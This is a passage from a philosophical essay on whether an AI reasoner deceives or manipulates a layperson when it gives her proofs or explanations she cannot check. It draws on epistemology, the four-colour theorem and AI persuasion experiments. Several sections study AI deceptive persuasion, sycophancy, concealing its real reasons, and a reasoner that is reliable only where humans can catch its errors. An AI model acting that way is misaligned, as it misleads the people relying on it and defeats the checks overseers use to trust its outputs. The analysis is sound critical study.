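Klenk has developed this idea into a general theory. On his account, influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the speaker didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the listener. He first called this "carelessness", but the word made people think of lazy manipulators. Many manipulators are careful schemers, so in *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it "indifference" instead. On this theory a machine can manipulate without having intentions, because a method can have a function that nobody chose. For example, software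 may test several designs for a web page and automatically adopt the one that sells most. If that design tricks customers, the company has manipulated them, even though it never asked for a deceptive design.

In version 1, whether the reasoner manipulated Ada depends on why it chose the proof, which we haven't specified. It manipulated her if it chose the proof because she would be impressed, but not if it chose it because the proof shows why P is true. A good record doesn't settle which motive it had, because a reasoner that only wanted to convince people might still be right 98% of the time, for instance if it mostly argued for true statements because they were easier to defend.

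A further difficulty is that the reasoner knows Ada can't follow the proof, so it can hardly be aiming to show her its reasons. If revealing reasons means making the listener see them, nobody can give her a proof of P without some motive other than revealing reasons. One could answer that it is enough to publish the steps for anyone able to follow them. Or the reasoner could reveal its record, which is a reason Ada can use. Klenk admits that his theory needs a fuller account of what revealing reasons involves.

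He suggests testing for indifference by working out what the speaker would have said if it had wanted to reveal its reasons, and comparing that with what it did say. In version 4, a speaker with that aim would probably have given Ada an outline of the real proof, or the analogy with a warning. The difference is a sign of manipulation. In version 1, it would have given her the valid proof, as the indifferent reasoner did, so the test does not detect the indifference. Detecting it would require a case where honesty and persuasiveness conflict, such as a true statement whose only known proof is long and ugly but which can also be supported by an elegant fallacy.

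How bad indifference is may depend on whether the listener expects it. *Sophistry on steroids* compares persuasive AI to the sophists of ancient Greece, who had a reputation for arguing any side for a fee, because a chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong or that it is fine, depending on what the user requests. But the paper also points out that people who care which side wins sometimes lie for that reason. We don't usually accuse a barrister of manipulating a jury just because she would have argued the other side if it had hired her. The jury knows this and can allow for it. But Ada assumes that someone who offers her a proof thinks it is valid, and an indifferent reasoner takes advantage of that assumption.

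Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* considers a speaker who does care about the truth. He argues for a thesis he believes and can justify, but deliberately leaves out a fact because he suspects it would mislead his listener. Suppose an eminent mathematician has published an objection to the proof of P. The reasoner knows the objection is mistaken, but doesn't mention it because Ada would take it seriously. The reasoner isn't indifferent to her having good reasons, and it has kept her from being swayed by a bad one, but it has also decided for her what she should weigh. An expert could have dismissed the objection, whereas Ada would have learned that somebody qualified had doubts, which is useful to a person who has to rely on other people's opinions.

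### Why not judge by the result?

Tarsney would still judge by whether people would endorse the results on informed reflection, even if a system had persuaded them by appealing to intuitions or mental shortcuts. He also doesn't think secrecy is essential to manipulation, since advertisements can manipulate people who know they are seeing advertisements.

The flattery at the start of this section is awkward for Tarsney. The better-informed Ada endorses a credence of 0.98, but she might be annoyed at how she got it. He could say that her annoyance is about manners, not about whether someone misled her. The more serious complaint is that flattery would have worked just as well for Q, and a method that spreads falsehoods as well as it spreads truths is dangerous even when it spreads a truth.

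That seems to me the best reason to care about method, but it applies to many uncheckable proofs as well as to flattery. In version 2, Ada has no evidence that this reasoner's convincing arguments usually have true conclusions. If we condemn the flattery because a liar could use it just as well, it is hard not to condemn the proof for the same reason.

### Manipulation and deception

If the proof can be manipulative, we also need to know whether manipulation is a kind of deception. Jones and Bergen define deception as manipulation that works by inducing false beliefs, so on their view all deception is manipulation. Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville likewise describe deception as covert manipulation. But Radim Bělohrad thinks that all manipulation is deception, because manipulators hide their intentions and so leave people with false beliefs about those intentions.

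The difference matters for the reasoner that chose a valid proof only because it was persuasive. Taken on its own, Krstić and Saville's formula implies that the reasoner deceived Ada if it manipulated her covertly and on purpose, even though P is true. According to Jones and Bergen, it deceived her only if she ended up with a false belief about something. Bělohrad would say she had a false belief about its motives.

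Cohen (2023) argues in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* that deception and manipulation only partly overlap. Suppose a grumpy man knows the way to the market but tells a passer-by that he doesn't, to avoid a conversation. He deceives her, but he doesn't work on her psychology in the way we associate with manipulation. A mother can also manipulate her daughter without deceiving her, by making her feel guilty about a trivial decision when the daughter sees what her mother is doing but gives in anyway.

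Cohen also denies that hiding one's intentions is always deceptive. In one of his examples, Nicole needs a shelf. Her neighbour Isaac, once a proud carpenter, has felt worthless since a stroke, so instead of buying one, she asks him to make it. He thinks she wants help, but her main purpose is to help him. Cohen thinks she has manipulated Isaac but not deceived him, because people have no general duty to announce their motives. He accepts Thomas Carson's point that withholding information can be deceptive if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it.

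I doubt that this excuses the indifferent reasoner. In his earlier article, Cohen distinguishes ordinary motives from a speaker's not knowing, or not caring, whether what he states is true, and he thinks that such ignorance or indifference does bear on deception. The reasoner that would have used a fallacy just as readily is hiding its indifference to truth, and anyone who asks for a proof clearly expects the person giving it to care whether it is valid. So by Cohen's own distinction, the reasoner may well have deceived Ada about itself, though not about P.

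He holds that deception gives a person's judgement false information, while manipulation interferes with how that judgement works. In one of his examples of manipulation, a company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers wrongly conclude that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, though the company has told them nothing false. A reasoner could do something similar by setting its proof in the typeface of a famous journal.

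The plain proof in version 1 gives Ada no false information and doesn't interfere with her judgement, though it is too difficult for her to judge. Cohen doubts that purely rational persuasion exists in human affairs outside fields such as logic and mathematics, because feelings and circumstances affect what people find convincing. Ada's case suggests that mathematics is an exception only for people who can follow the argument.

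### A warning sign for the persuader

AI companies need to tell their systems how to persuade people before philosophers have settled these questions. In *Claude's Constitution*, the 2026 document describing the character Anthropic wants its AI model to have, Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as trying to influence people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". They list well-reasoned arguments among the legitimate means but don't say whether the listener must be able to follow them. They acknowledge that the line between manipulating someone and respecting her reason can be ethically complicated, and they expect such questions to become more pressing as AIs gain larger epistemic advantages over people.

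Their rule of thumb is that it is "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling her about, or that it expects would upset her if she found out. The table applies this rule to the reasoner's dealings with Ada.

| Version | What the reasoner would have to tell her | Red flag? |
|---|---|---|
| 1: valid proof, good record | She can't check the proof and is relying on its record | No |
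| 2: valid proof, no record | She can't check the proof and is going by how it looks | Possibly |
| 3: flawed proof, honest mistake | The same as in version 1 or 2, because it thinks the proof is valid | The same as in version 1 or 2 |
| 3: flawed proof, deliberate lie | It knows that the proof is flawed | Yes |
| 4: analogy as a teaching aid | The analogy is not its real reason for accepting P | No |
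| 4: analogy as concealment | The analogy is there to hide its real reason | Yes |

The rule distinguishes a helpful analogy from an evasive one, and a liar from a reasoner that made a mistake, but it can't distinguish a valid proof from a flawed one offered in good faith by a reasoner with the same record. Although a test for manipulation doesn't need to make that last distinction, a system could follow the rule perfectly and still convince Ada of many false things.

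It also doesn't clearly separate versions 1 and 2. An honest reasoner with no record might be comfortable admitting that Ada has only appearances to go on, and she might not mind hearing it. It would be more revealing to ask whether the reasoner would still persuade her after admitting this. Ada could hear everything in the table and sensibly stay at 0.98 in version 1, but in version 2 she might fall back to about 0.56, the level her own reading supports. That drop would show that the proof had been persuading her of more than she had grounds for.

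The rule also gives false alarms about some acts of kindness. Nicole, for example, would hardly want to tell Isaac why she asked him for a shelf. The rule also works only if the reasoner is uncomfortable about the right things, and a system trained with rewards for convincing people might see nothing to hide. Ada can't apply the rule on the system's behalf, because if she asks how it is persuading her, a liar with a good record can give the answer that fits version 1.

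Askell and Carlsmith address the difference between versions 1 and 2 more directly when they discuss dependence. People reasonably rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia for information they can't easily verify, and the document allows relying on AI in the same way, provided that the source is reliable and people's trust is sensitive to whether it is. In version 2 the reasoner might be as reliable as any doctor, but Ada would have trusted it just as much if it weren't.

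## The view that this is ordinary trust in a better reasoner

The fourth answer is based on the comparison with a doctor. Ada probably believes that smoking causes lung cancer, although she hasn't read the studies and might not be able to judge them if she did. On this view, she believes P in the same way, relying on the reasoner as a patient relies on a cardiologist. We don't normally think cardiologists are deceiving their patients just because the patients can't read an echocardiogram.

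*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) defends relying on experts whose reasoning we can't check. Hardwig imagines a layman who hasn't done the research behind a claim, could perhaps never do it, can't judge the results and may not even understand them. He argues that the layman can still rationally believe the claim if he has good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for it, because otherwise we would have to say that people become less rational as their society discovers more.

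He also thinks that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. If Ada notices what looks like a gap in the proof, she can ask the reasoner about it. But if the reasoner replies that the gap is harmless, she should normally accept this, even if her objection still seems good to her. The exception is when she has grounds to suspect that the reasoner is lying, biased or covering up a mistake. Hardwig observes that these suspicions matter more to laymen than to an expert's colleagues, who can test the argument itself. Ada can't follow the proof of P, so she needs to ask about the reasoner's character.

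It is harder to say whether she can *know* P in this way. Hardwig describes a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Many of the authors couldn't have said how the team had arrived at a given number. If knowing something requires having the evidence for it, none of them knew what their own paper reported. Hardwig suggests that either people can know things "vicariously", in which case Ada can know P, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any member. In the second case, Ada and the reasoner would know P together, even though she contributed little.

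### Whom to accept as an authority

Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, describes Zagzebski's test for accepting someone as an authority. The test is met if you conscientiously judge that adopting the other person's belief is more likely to give you a belief that survives your own careful reflection than working the matter out yourself. The authority's belief then replaces your other reasons rather than adding to them. If the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had as much reason to believe that. When you rely on what someone tells you, you also have to trust that she is sincere.

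Ada can apply this test in version 1, where the proof is valid and the reasoner has a good record. Reading the proof herself would give her a credence of only about 0.56, whereas the reasoner has been right about 98 of 100 comparable statements. In version 2 the reasoner has no record, so she has much less to base the judgement on. Zagzebski thinks we still have some reason to believe strangers. She argues that because I have to trust my own faculties, and other people's are much like mine, consistency requires me to trust theirs too. Similarly, I naturally tell the truth unless I have a special reason not to, so other people probably do too, which gives me reason to trust their sincerity.

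These arguments depend on the reasoner resembling the person who trusts it, and a much better reasoner than Ada may not resemble her much, particularly if it is a machine. Baril also doubts the step from trusting oneself to trusting other people. Zagzebski argues that we should trust our own faculties because we would otherwise suffer inner conflict. Baril compares this to trusting yourself because someone will give you a cupcake if you do, which is no reason to trust anybody else.

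The idea that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons is also controversial. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that it has problematic results. In Ada's case, whether she sets her own reasons aside makes little difference if the authority is good enough. Suppose readers like her see an apparent gap in 30% of proofs of true statements and 60% of proofs of false ones, and she sees one in the proof of P. If the reasoner's record replaces her own reasons, her confidence in P stays at 0.98. If she counts both, the gap halves her odds from 49 to 24.5, and her confidence drops to 0.96. With an authority that is right only three times in four, the same gap would lower her confidence from 0.75 to 0.60, so ignoring it would be a more serious mistake.

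### A proof that nobody has read

If Ada can't follow the proof, her belief in P rests on trust, even though a mathematical proof may seem to give her something better. Philosophers argued about a similar question after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by computer in 1977. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which took a computer more than a month to check and which no human could check by hand. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Appel's account of an early audience that split by age. People over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, and people under forty couldn't believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was.

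In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-color theorem was the first theorem that people knew only from experience. Nobody had checked the whole proof, so their confidence depended on a further premise, that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Pure reasoning can't establish that premise, because it is about a piece of equipment, like the claim that a telescope is accurate, so on his view running the program was an experiment.

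Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain his position by comparing computers with memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof can use a lemma she remembers proving that morning without first testing her memory. She is entitled to rely on her memory unless something suggests that it is faulty, and she infers the theorem from the mathematics she remembers, not from a premise about her brain. Burge thinks Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it was doing their reasoning for them. It did what they would have done, only faster, and at any moment they could in principle have said which map it was checking and how. A thermometer doesn't do anyone's reasoning, so trusting one is an empirical matter.

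Burge contrasts the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations are so opaque that we don't really understand the reasoning. Ada is in almost exactly this situation. If enough of the genius's past claims have been true, we have inductive grounds for believing new ones, but we don't have the purely mathematical grounds that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey say the same of today's language models, because nobody can state the rules by which a trained model gets from a question to its answer. They make an exception if a program that people understand has checked the proof.

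So Tymoczko and Burge, who disagree about the computer, would apparently agree that Ada's grounds for P are empirical, even though P is a theorem and she has a valid proof of it on her desk. Duede and Davey go on to deny that belief in the genius amounts to mathematical knowledge, though they admit in an early version of their paper that Burge might not agree. Hardwig presumably wouldn't deny Ada knowledge just because her grounds are second-hand.

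Empirical grounds can be strong. Secco and Pereira report that the logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko about how we know the four-colour theorem, but thought that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a human's. They also quote Paul Teller, who pointed out that a proof he can't follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense. The reasoner can therefore truthfully tell Ada that it has given her a proof of P. But she might easily conclude, falsely, that she now has a mathematician's reasons for believing P.

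### Being misled about one's grounds

A speaker can therefore be honest about a conclusion while misleading the listener about her own grounds for believing it. This is the most useful point the fourth view adds, because the argument so far has mostly been about whether the reasoner deceived Ada about P.

Earlier in the history of the four-colour theorem, mathematicians were right about the theorem but wrong about their grounds for believing it. In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that, according to Quanta Magazine (2023), mathematicians accepted for over a decade. A second proof followed a year later. Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* reports that both were overturned eleven years after Kempe's appeared, when Percy Heawood found a flaw in it. Kempe need not have deceived anyone, since a person can make an honest mistake about grounds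 as well as about conclusions. His attempt was still valuable because it contained ideas that appeared in the eventual proof. This fits Weatherall and Wolfson's claim, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, that a proof need not be formally correct to help people know or understand something, and that correctness alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

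Ada can be wrong about her grounds in several ways. She may mistakenly think she has checked the proof when she has only failed to find a mistake, or that she understands why P is true, or that she has heard the reasoner's own reason for accepting P. She could check a formal proof line by line and still be wrong in thinking she understands why P is true.

Even though P is true, it matters whether Ada knows why she believes it, because what a belief rests on determines which news should change it. Suppose she learns that someone invented half of the reasoner's past successes. If she knows that she is relying on its record, she will become less confident in P, as she should. If she thinks she has checked the proof, she will see no reason to worry. She may also mislead other people. If she tells her friend Ben that she has been through the proof, he will think that she and the reasoner have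 each checked it, when only the reasoner has.

The traditional definition and Tarsney's differ on whether the proof of P is deceptive, but by either one, the reasoner deceived Ada if it deliberately led her to believe that she had checked the proof. A better-informed Ada wouldn't endorse that belief, because it takes no mathematical talent to discover that she skipped most of the steps. The definitions differ about this belief only if the reasoner gave it to her by accident.

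### The wrong reason for a true conclusion

In version 4, the reasoner supports a true conclusion with an explanation that is not its real reason for believing it. Suppose, for example, that the reasoner knows the four-colour theorem from a calculation like Appel and Haken's, and Ada asks why the theorem is true. The reasoner replies that on a flat map no five countries can all border one another, so nobody ever needs a fifth colour. Ada tries to draw five such countries, fails, and is convinced.

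Five countries can't all border one another, and four colours are enough, but the second fact doesn't follow from the first. If five countries form a ring around a lake, each touching only its two neighbours, then no three of them all border one another, so by the same reasoning two colours should be enough. But once you have coloured four of them red, blue, red, blue in order, the fifth touches both a red country and a blue one, so it needs a third colour.

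The reasoner's real reason for believing the theorem is whatever its confidence depends on, which may differ from what first gave it the idea. Mathematicians often publish a proof that has little to do with how they found the result, and this deceives nobody because they offer the proof only as a justification. The reasoner knows that the argument about five countries fails, yet it still believes the theorem. It would reconsider if it found a serious fault in the calculation, so the calculation is its real reason.

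Ada now has a true belief about maps and three false beliefs about what supports it. She thinks that the fact about five countries proves the theorem, that the reasoner accepts the theorem because of that fact, and that she no longer has to take the reasoner's word for anything. As a result, she will misjudge which news bears on the theorem. If her nephew shows her the ring of five countries, she may give up the theorem, although the ring is no evidence against it. Secco and Pereira mention that in the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in Appel and Haken's work. Appel and Haken concluded that the error didn't affect the result, but anyone who believed the theorem because of their calculation had good reason to ask whether it did, and Ada wouldn't have seen why it concerned her.

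Whether the reasoner deceived her depends partly on what it told her about the explanation:

- If it said that this was only a way of making the theorem plausible, and that the real support was a long calculation, it hasn't deceived her. In version 1's circumstances she can keep her credence of 0.98, because the reasoner's record supports it.
- If it meant her to take the explanation for its real reason, knowing that it was not, it deceived her about its reason even by the traditional definition. It also deceived her about the mathematics if it meant her to believe that the inference was valid.
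- If it only wanted to give her a feel for the subject and didn't think about what she would conclude, the traditional definition acquits it. Tarsney's does not, at least on the question of whether one fact follows from the other. Well-informed people can settle that with the ring of five countries, and the explanation moved Ada away from the answer they would give.

Tarsney's definition seems more useful to me in the last of these cases. The reasoner's good intentions will not help Ada when she applies the same bad rule to another map.

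The reasoner may also not know its own reason. A language model may produce the explanation about five countries without any access to the process that led it to accept the theorem. It then can't honestly present the explanation as its reason, but it can't give the real one either. The best it can do is say so and offer the explanation as a separate, weak argument for the theorem.

A simplification needn't be misleading. Heawood, who found the flaw in Kempe's proof, also proved that five colours are always enough, and a patient amateur can follow a proof of that. The reasoner could explain that proof to Ada and then tell her that proving four are enough took a computer. This would give her less understanding than she thinks she gets from the argument about five countries, but what she understood would be true.

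### The feeling of having understood

The bad explanation is more satisfying than the good one. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that this is dangerous because people use the feeling of clarity as a sign that they can stop thinking about something. We need some such sign, because nobody has time to investigate every question fully, but relying on this one makes us vulnerable to anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding. Conspiracy theories are one of his examples. They seem to explain many puzzling events at once, which makes further inquiry feel unnecessary.

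In Ada's case the feeling is partly justified, which makes it more dangerous. She discovered something true for herself by trying to draw five countries that all touched each other, but she stopped one step before the mistake. A list of 1,834 cases would not have given her that satisfaction, and she would have known that she was relying on someone else.

Real understanding usually lets a person handle new cases, so Ada could test herself by using the explanation to predict how many colours the ring needs. She would predict two, try it, and see that something was wrong. But she is unlikely to test herself if she feels she already understands, and a reasoner trying to mislead her could choose an explanation that fails only in cases she would never think of.

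### What honesty requires

Giving someone a proof suggests that she needn't take your word for the conclusion. Just telling her the conclusion doesn't suggest this, so it leaves her in less doubt about what she is relying on. A reasoner that gives her a proof she can't check therefore has to explain why it suggested that she needn't take its word.

For a 500-page proof, the better reasoner might tell her that she has followed the first twelve pages, that nobody else has checked the other 488, and that her best reason for believing P is that 98 of the reasoner's last 100 comparable claims turned out to be true. It should add what those claims were about and who judged them. If it offers a picture or an analogy, it should say whether its confidence depends on that picture or analogy.

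The reasoner needs to warn Ada only when she would otherwise be mistaken about her grounds for believing the conclusion. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic needn't remind patients that they haven't read the trials, because they already know. A proof or a neat explanation is more likely to mislead Ada about her grounds than a bare answer is.

A warning may also fail. Ada could read that the argument about five countries isn't the real reason, agree, and still feel that she understands the theorem. If the reasoner cares whether she is misled, showing her the ring would be better than printing a disclaimer.

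### How a novice chooses an expert

Even if Ada knows she is relying on trust, she still needs a way to tell whether the reasoner deserves it. Hardwig admits that a layman who asks good questions will catch only the more obvious quacks, because he would generally have to know what doctors know to be sure his own doctor was incompetent. He can ask other doctors, but then he is relying on them.

Alvin Goldman examined this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He considered a novice faced with two experts who disagree, and suggested five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments the experts give, what other experts think, the experts' credentials, any interests or biases, and their track records. Most of these are less helpful when one party reasons far better than everyone else.

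A novice who can't judge what two experts are saying can still notice which of them answers objections more quickly, but a much abler reasoner would probably win the debate whichever side it took. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it appears if they aren't independent. Goldman points out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's word if they would have agreed with him whatever he said, and a thousand copies of the same AI model might be in a similar position. Credentials require somebody competent to award them. Hardwig prefers to identify experts by their sustained inquiry into a subject, which he thinks outsiders can often recognise, but this is little help in judging a machine that answers in a second.

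Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on how to think about AI systems as sources of knowledge, describes a version of Goldman's problem that Rico Hauswald calls the "subject/2-AI" problem. An ordinary person has to choose between two AI systems that disagree about something she can't judge. Suppose one reasoner gives Ada a proof of P and another gives her a proof that P is false. If they have equally good records and make mistakes independently, she should go back to 0.5. If one is right 98% of the time and the other 95%, she should favour the better one, but only with a credence of about 0.72:

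(0.98 × 0.05) / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) ≈ 0.72

So a second opinion can matter a great deal, even if she understands neither proof.

Bell also asks whether a machine can give testimony. Most philosophers think that testimony requires an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack. Hauswald therefore revises the concept of an epistemic authority to include machines. Bell would rather treat an AI system as if it were a human witness and examine where the comparison holds. It may fail for sincerity. Zagzebski's argument that people naturally tell the truth doesn't obviously apply to a language model, and Bell mentions the models' sycophancy, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If Ada let the reasoner know that she was hoping for a proof of P, she should give its answer less weight.

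### Whether a record carries over

That leaves the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. Most people can't follow an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will happen, but they can look up on the day and see whether it was right. People may never be able to check P in this way, and the reasoner's record covers only questions that they could check.

One danger is that uncheckable questions are harder. Suppose a reasoner makes a fatal error on one page in 10,000, and the errors are independent of one another. About 999 in 1,000 of its ten-page proofs will be sound, which is an excellent record. But only about one in 400 of its 60,000-page proofs will be. Even if the reasoner is equally careful with both, Ada can infer very little about its long proofs from its record on short ones.

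The other danger is that it behaves differently when nobody can check. Suppose Ada thinks there is a 90% chance that the reasoner is equally reliable everywhere, and a 10% chance that it is reliable only where people can catch its mistakes and no better than a coin toss elsewhere. Both kinds of reasoner would have the same record, so the record can't tell her which kind she has. Her credence in P should be:

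0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.93

A million more successes at the same rate would leave it there.

Ada could better judge the reasoner if people later found the answers to some questions that had looked uncheckable when it answered them. Given five such questions, a reasoner that was only guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time, whereas an honest one with 98% accuracy would get them all right about 90% of the time. Five correct answers would therefore reduce Ada's 10% suspicion to about 0.4%, and her credence in P could return to almost 0.98.

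But we can judge a reasoner's unchecked answers by its checked ones only if it can't predict which questions people will eventually settle. Doctors generally can't predict which of their diagnoses a post-mortem will test, so we can learn something about the rest from the ones it does test. A reasoner that understood the limits of human mathematics better than mathematicians do might know which of its proofs nobody would ever be able to check.

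## Whether listeners can tell sound arguments from unsound ones

If Ada can't rely on the reasoner's record, she still has the proof and the fact that it convinced her. How strongly that fact suggests the proof is sound depends on how often she would have found a bad proof just as convincing.

Suppose a reasoner tries to persuade her of many statements, half of them true and half false. It convinces her of 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, being convinced should take her from 0.5 to

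(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

A more persuasive reasoner might convince her of 95% of the true statements and 95% of the false ones. The same calculation then gives 0.5, so her credence should stay where it started. This reasoner gets her to accept more truths than the first, but her being convinced is no evidence that a statement is true, because only the ratio between the two rates matters. A reasoner that convinced her of 98% of truths could justify a credence of 0.98 in this way only if it convinced her of no more than 2% of falsehoods.

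Much of the disagreement about Ada depends on this ratio. If it is high, being convinced is good evidence even in version 2, where the reasoner has no record, and a better-informed Ada might endorse a figure well above 0.6. If it is close to 1, the valid proof in version 1 and the flawed proof in version 3 affect her in the same way, and the case is stronger for a strict standard that stops machines from convincing people of things they can't check. People who judge only by truth and intent can keep their verdicts at any ratio, but if it is low they have to admit that Ada can do little to protect herself.

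The view that this is ordinary trust depends less on whether listeners can tell sound arguments from unsound ones, at least in version 1, because there Ada relies on how often the reasoner argues for true statements and not on how convincing it is.

### Undercutting defeat

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of defeater, or reason to give up a belief. Suppose you believe it is hot outside because your thermometer reads 30°C. If a friend comes in covered in snow, you have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think it is cold. If you learn instead that the thermometer has been stuck at 30 for a week, you have an undercutting defeater, which removes your reason to think it is hot without giving you a reason to think it is cold. A proof that P is false would rebut Ada's belief in P. Learning that the reasoner convinces people of falsehoods as easily as truths would undercut it, which would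 return her confidence in P to 0.5 but no lower.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that AI could undermine a great many beliefs at once. Its premises are that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes, and that technical problems in training make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. If these systems' arguments are everywhere, people lose much of their justification for beliefs they formed by listening to arguments.

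The damage could also spread to honest human arguments. Suppose Ada's colleagues convince her of 90% of truths and 30% of falsehoods, and machines convince her of 95% of both. If half of the arguments she meets come from machines and she can't tell which half, the combined rates are 92.5% and 62.5%, and being convinced raises her confidence in a claim only to 0.60 instead of 0.75. She can't rely on her colleagues' arguments as much, even though they are as good as before. The paper also warns of more motivated reasoning, because someone who would like Q to be true could ask for a convincing argument that it is.

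The defeater affects a belief only to the extent that the belief rests on having been convinced. Someone who has worked through a five-line proof can also rely on the proof itself, provided she is right that she worked through it. Experts may have more to lose than Ada. Bad arguments in their own subject seldom convince them, so they can usually treat finding an argument convincing as evidence that it is correct. If a machine could often convince them with bad arguments, they might sensibly become as stubborn as laymen and miss some good new ideas.

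The premise about persuasiveness now looks stronger. *Sophistry on steroids* started from research suggesting that AI was roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to charity.

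The AI is still far from being able to persuade any person of any claim. When limited to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Whether truth has an advantage

The argument from undercutting defeat would fail if truths were much easier to argue for than falsehoods. Tarsney thinks it is generally easier to lead people towards the beliefs they would hold on informed reflection than away from them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems debate each other before a human judge. The premise of their proposal, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

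There is some sense in this. A liar has to keep his story consistent with whatever the listener already knows, and a proof of a false theorem must contain a mistake. But a liar can choose the most attractive story, whereas the truth may be long and unappealing. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that one wrong assertion can make a proof unsound even if the later steps are locally valid, and that the error can be invisible on the surface.

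Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared truthful and deceptive persuasion. They recruited 888 people online to take a ten-question quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered trivia, common illusions and forecasts. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone, and the others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers told the persuader whether to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for getting quiz takers to choose the assigned answer.

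People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For the human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. That looks like a large advantage for truth, but quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right, so they would have leaned towards the truth without anyone's help. With Claude, their accuracy was 82.4% when it argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, which averages about 69%. With human persuaders the average was 70%. Truthful and deceptive persuasion roughly cancelled out. (Liu and colleagues point out that starting at 70% leaves more room to fall than to rise, so the quiz may understate what truthful persuasion can do.)

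Quiz takers became warier of Claude with each question. Their agreement with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while their agreement with its right answers did not fall significantly. Those who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, instead of 72.6%. They apparently used a question they could judge to decide how far to trust Claude on the others.

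#### When listeners know very little

Most of the quiz takers knew something about the questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions about physics, probability and logic, which people get right only about half the time. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The last conversation was always about a question the student had been unsure of, and the model always disagreed with her. It persuaded her 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference small enough to be chance. The students got 51% of these questions right before the conversation and 47% after it.

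True claims were more persuasive in the first conversation, which was about a question the student had felt sure of. Across two experiments, the model changed 84% of students' minds when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Students who were confident and right presumably knew something that helped them resist.

The last column of the table shows the probability that someone who started at 0.5 would reach after being convinced. The quiz figures include people who would have chosen the persuader's answer anyway, so they overstate how much anyone could learn from being persuaded.

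| Persuader and questions | Convinced when it was right | Convinced when it was wrong | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans, quiz | 85.1% | 35.4% | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz | 88.6% | 45.7% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.5, questions students felt sure of | 84% | 57% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.5, questions students felt unsure of | 76% | 82% | 0.48 |

The bottom row is the closest to Ada's situation. It resembles the imaginary reasoner that convinced her of 95% of everything.

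Jones and colleagues also tested whether students could learn to distrust a bad adviser. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had been right four times won the fifth conversation 95% of the time, and one that had been wrong four times won it 61% of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 128 students without revealing the answers, the figures were 90% and 89%, so the model's earlier wrong answers made almost no difference.

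In another experiment, 420 students each had a last conversation about the question they had been most confidently right about, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had seen the answers to the earlier questions, a model with a perfect record talked 67% out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for a model that had always been wrong. A good record, which is Ada's best evidence in version 1, would therefore also make a liar more persuasive.

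Students who knew that a model had been wrong couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, those with the consistently wrong adviser rated honest error and deliberate deception almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale, although the model was following instructions to mislead them. If Ada found out that the proof of Q was flawed, she might still not know whether the reasoner had lied or made a mistake, and the traditional definition depends on which it was.

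#### Whether explanations help

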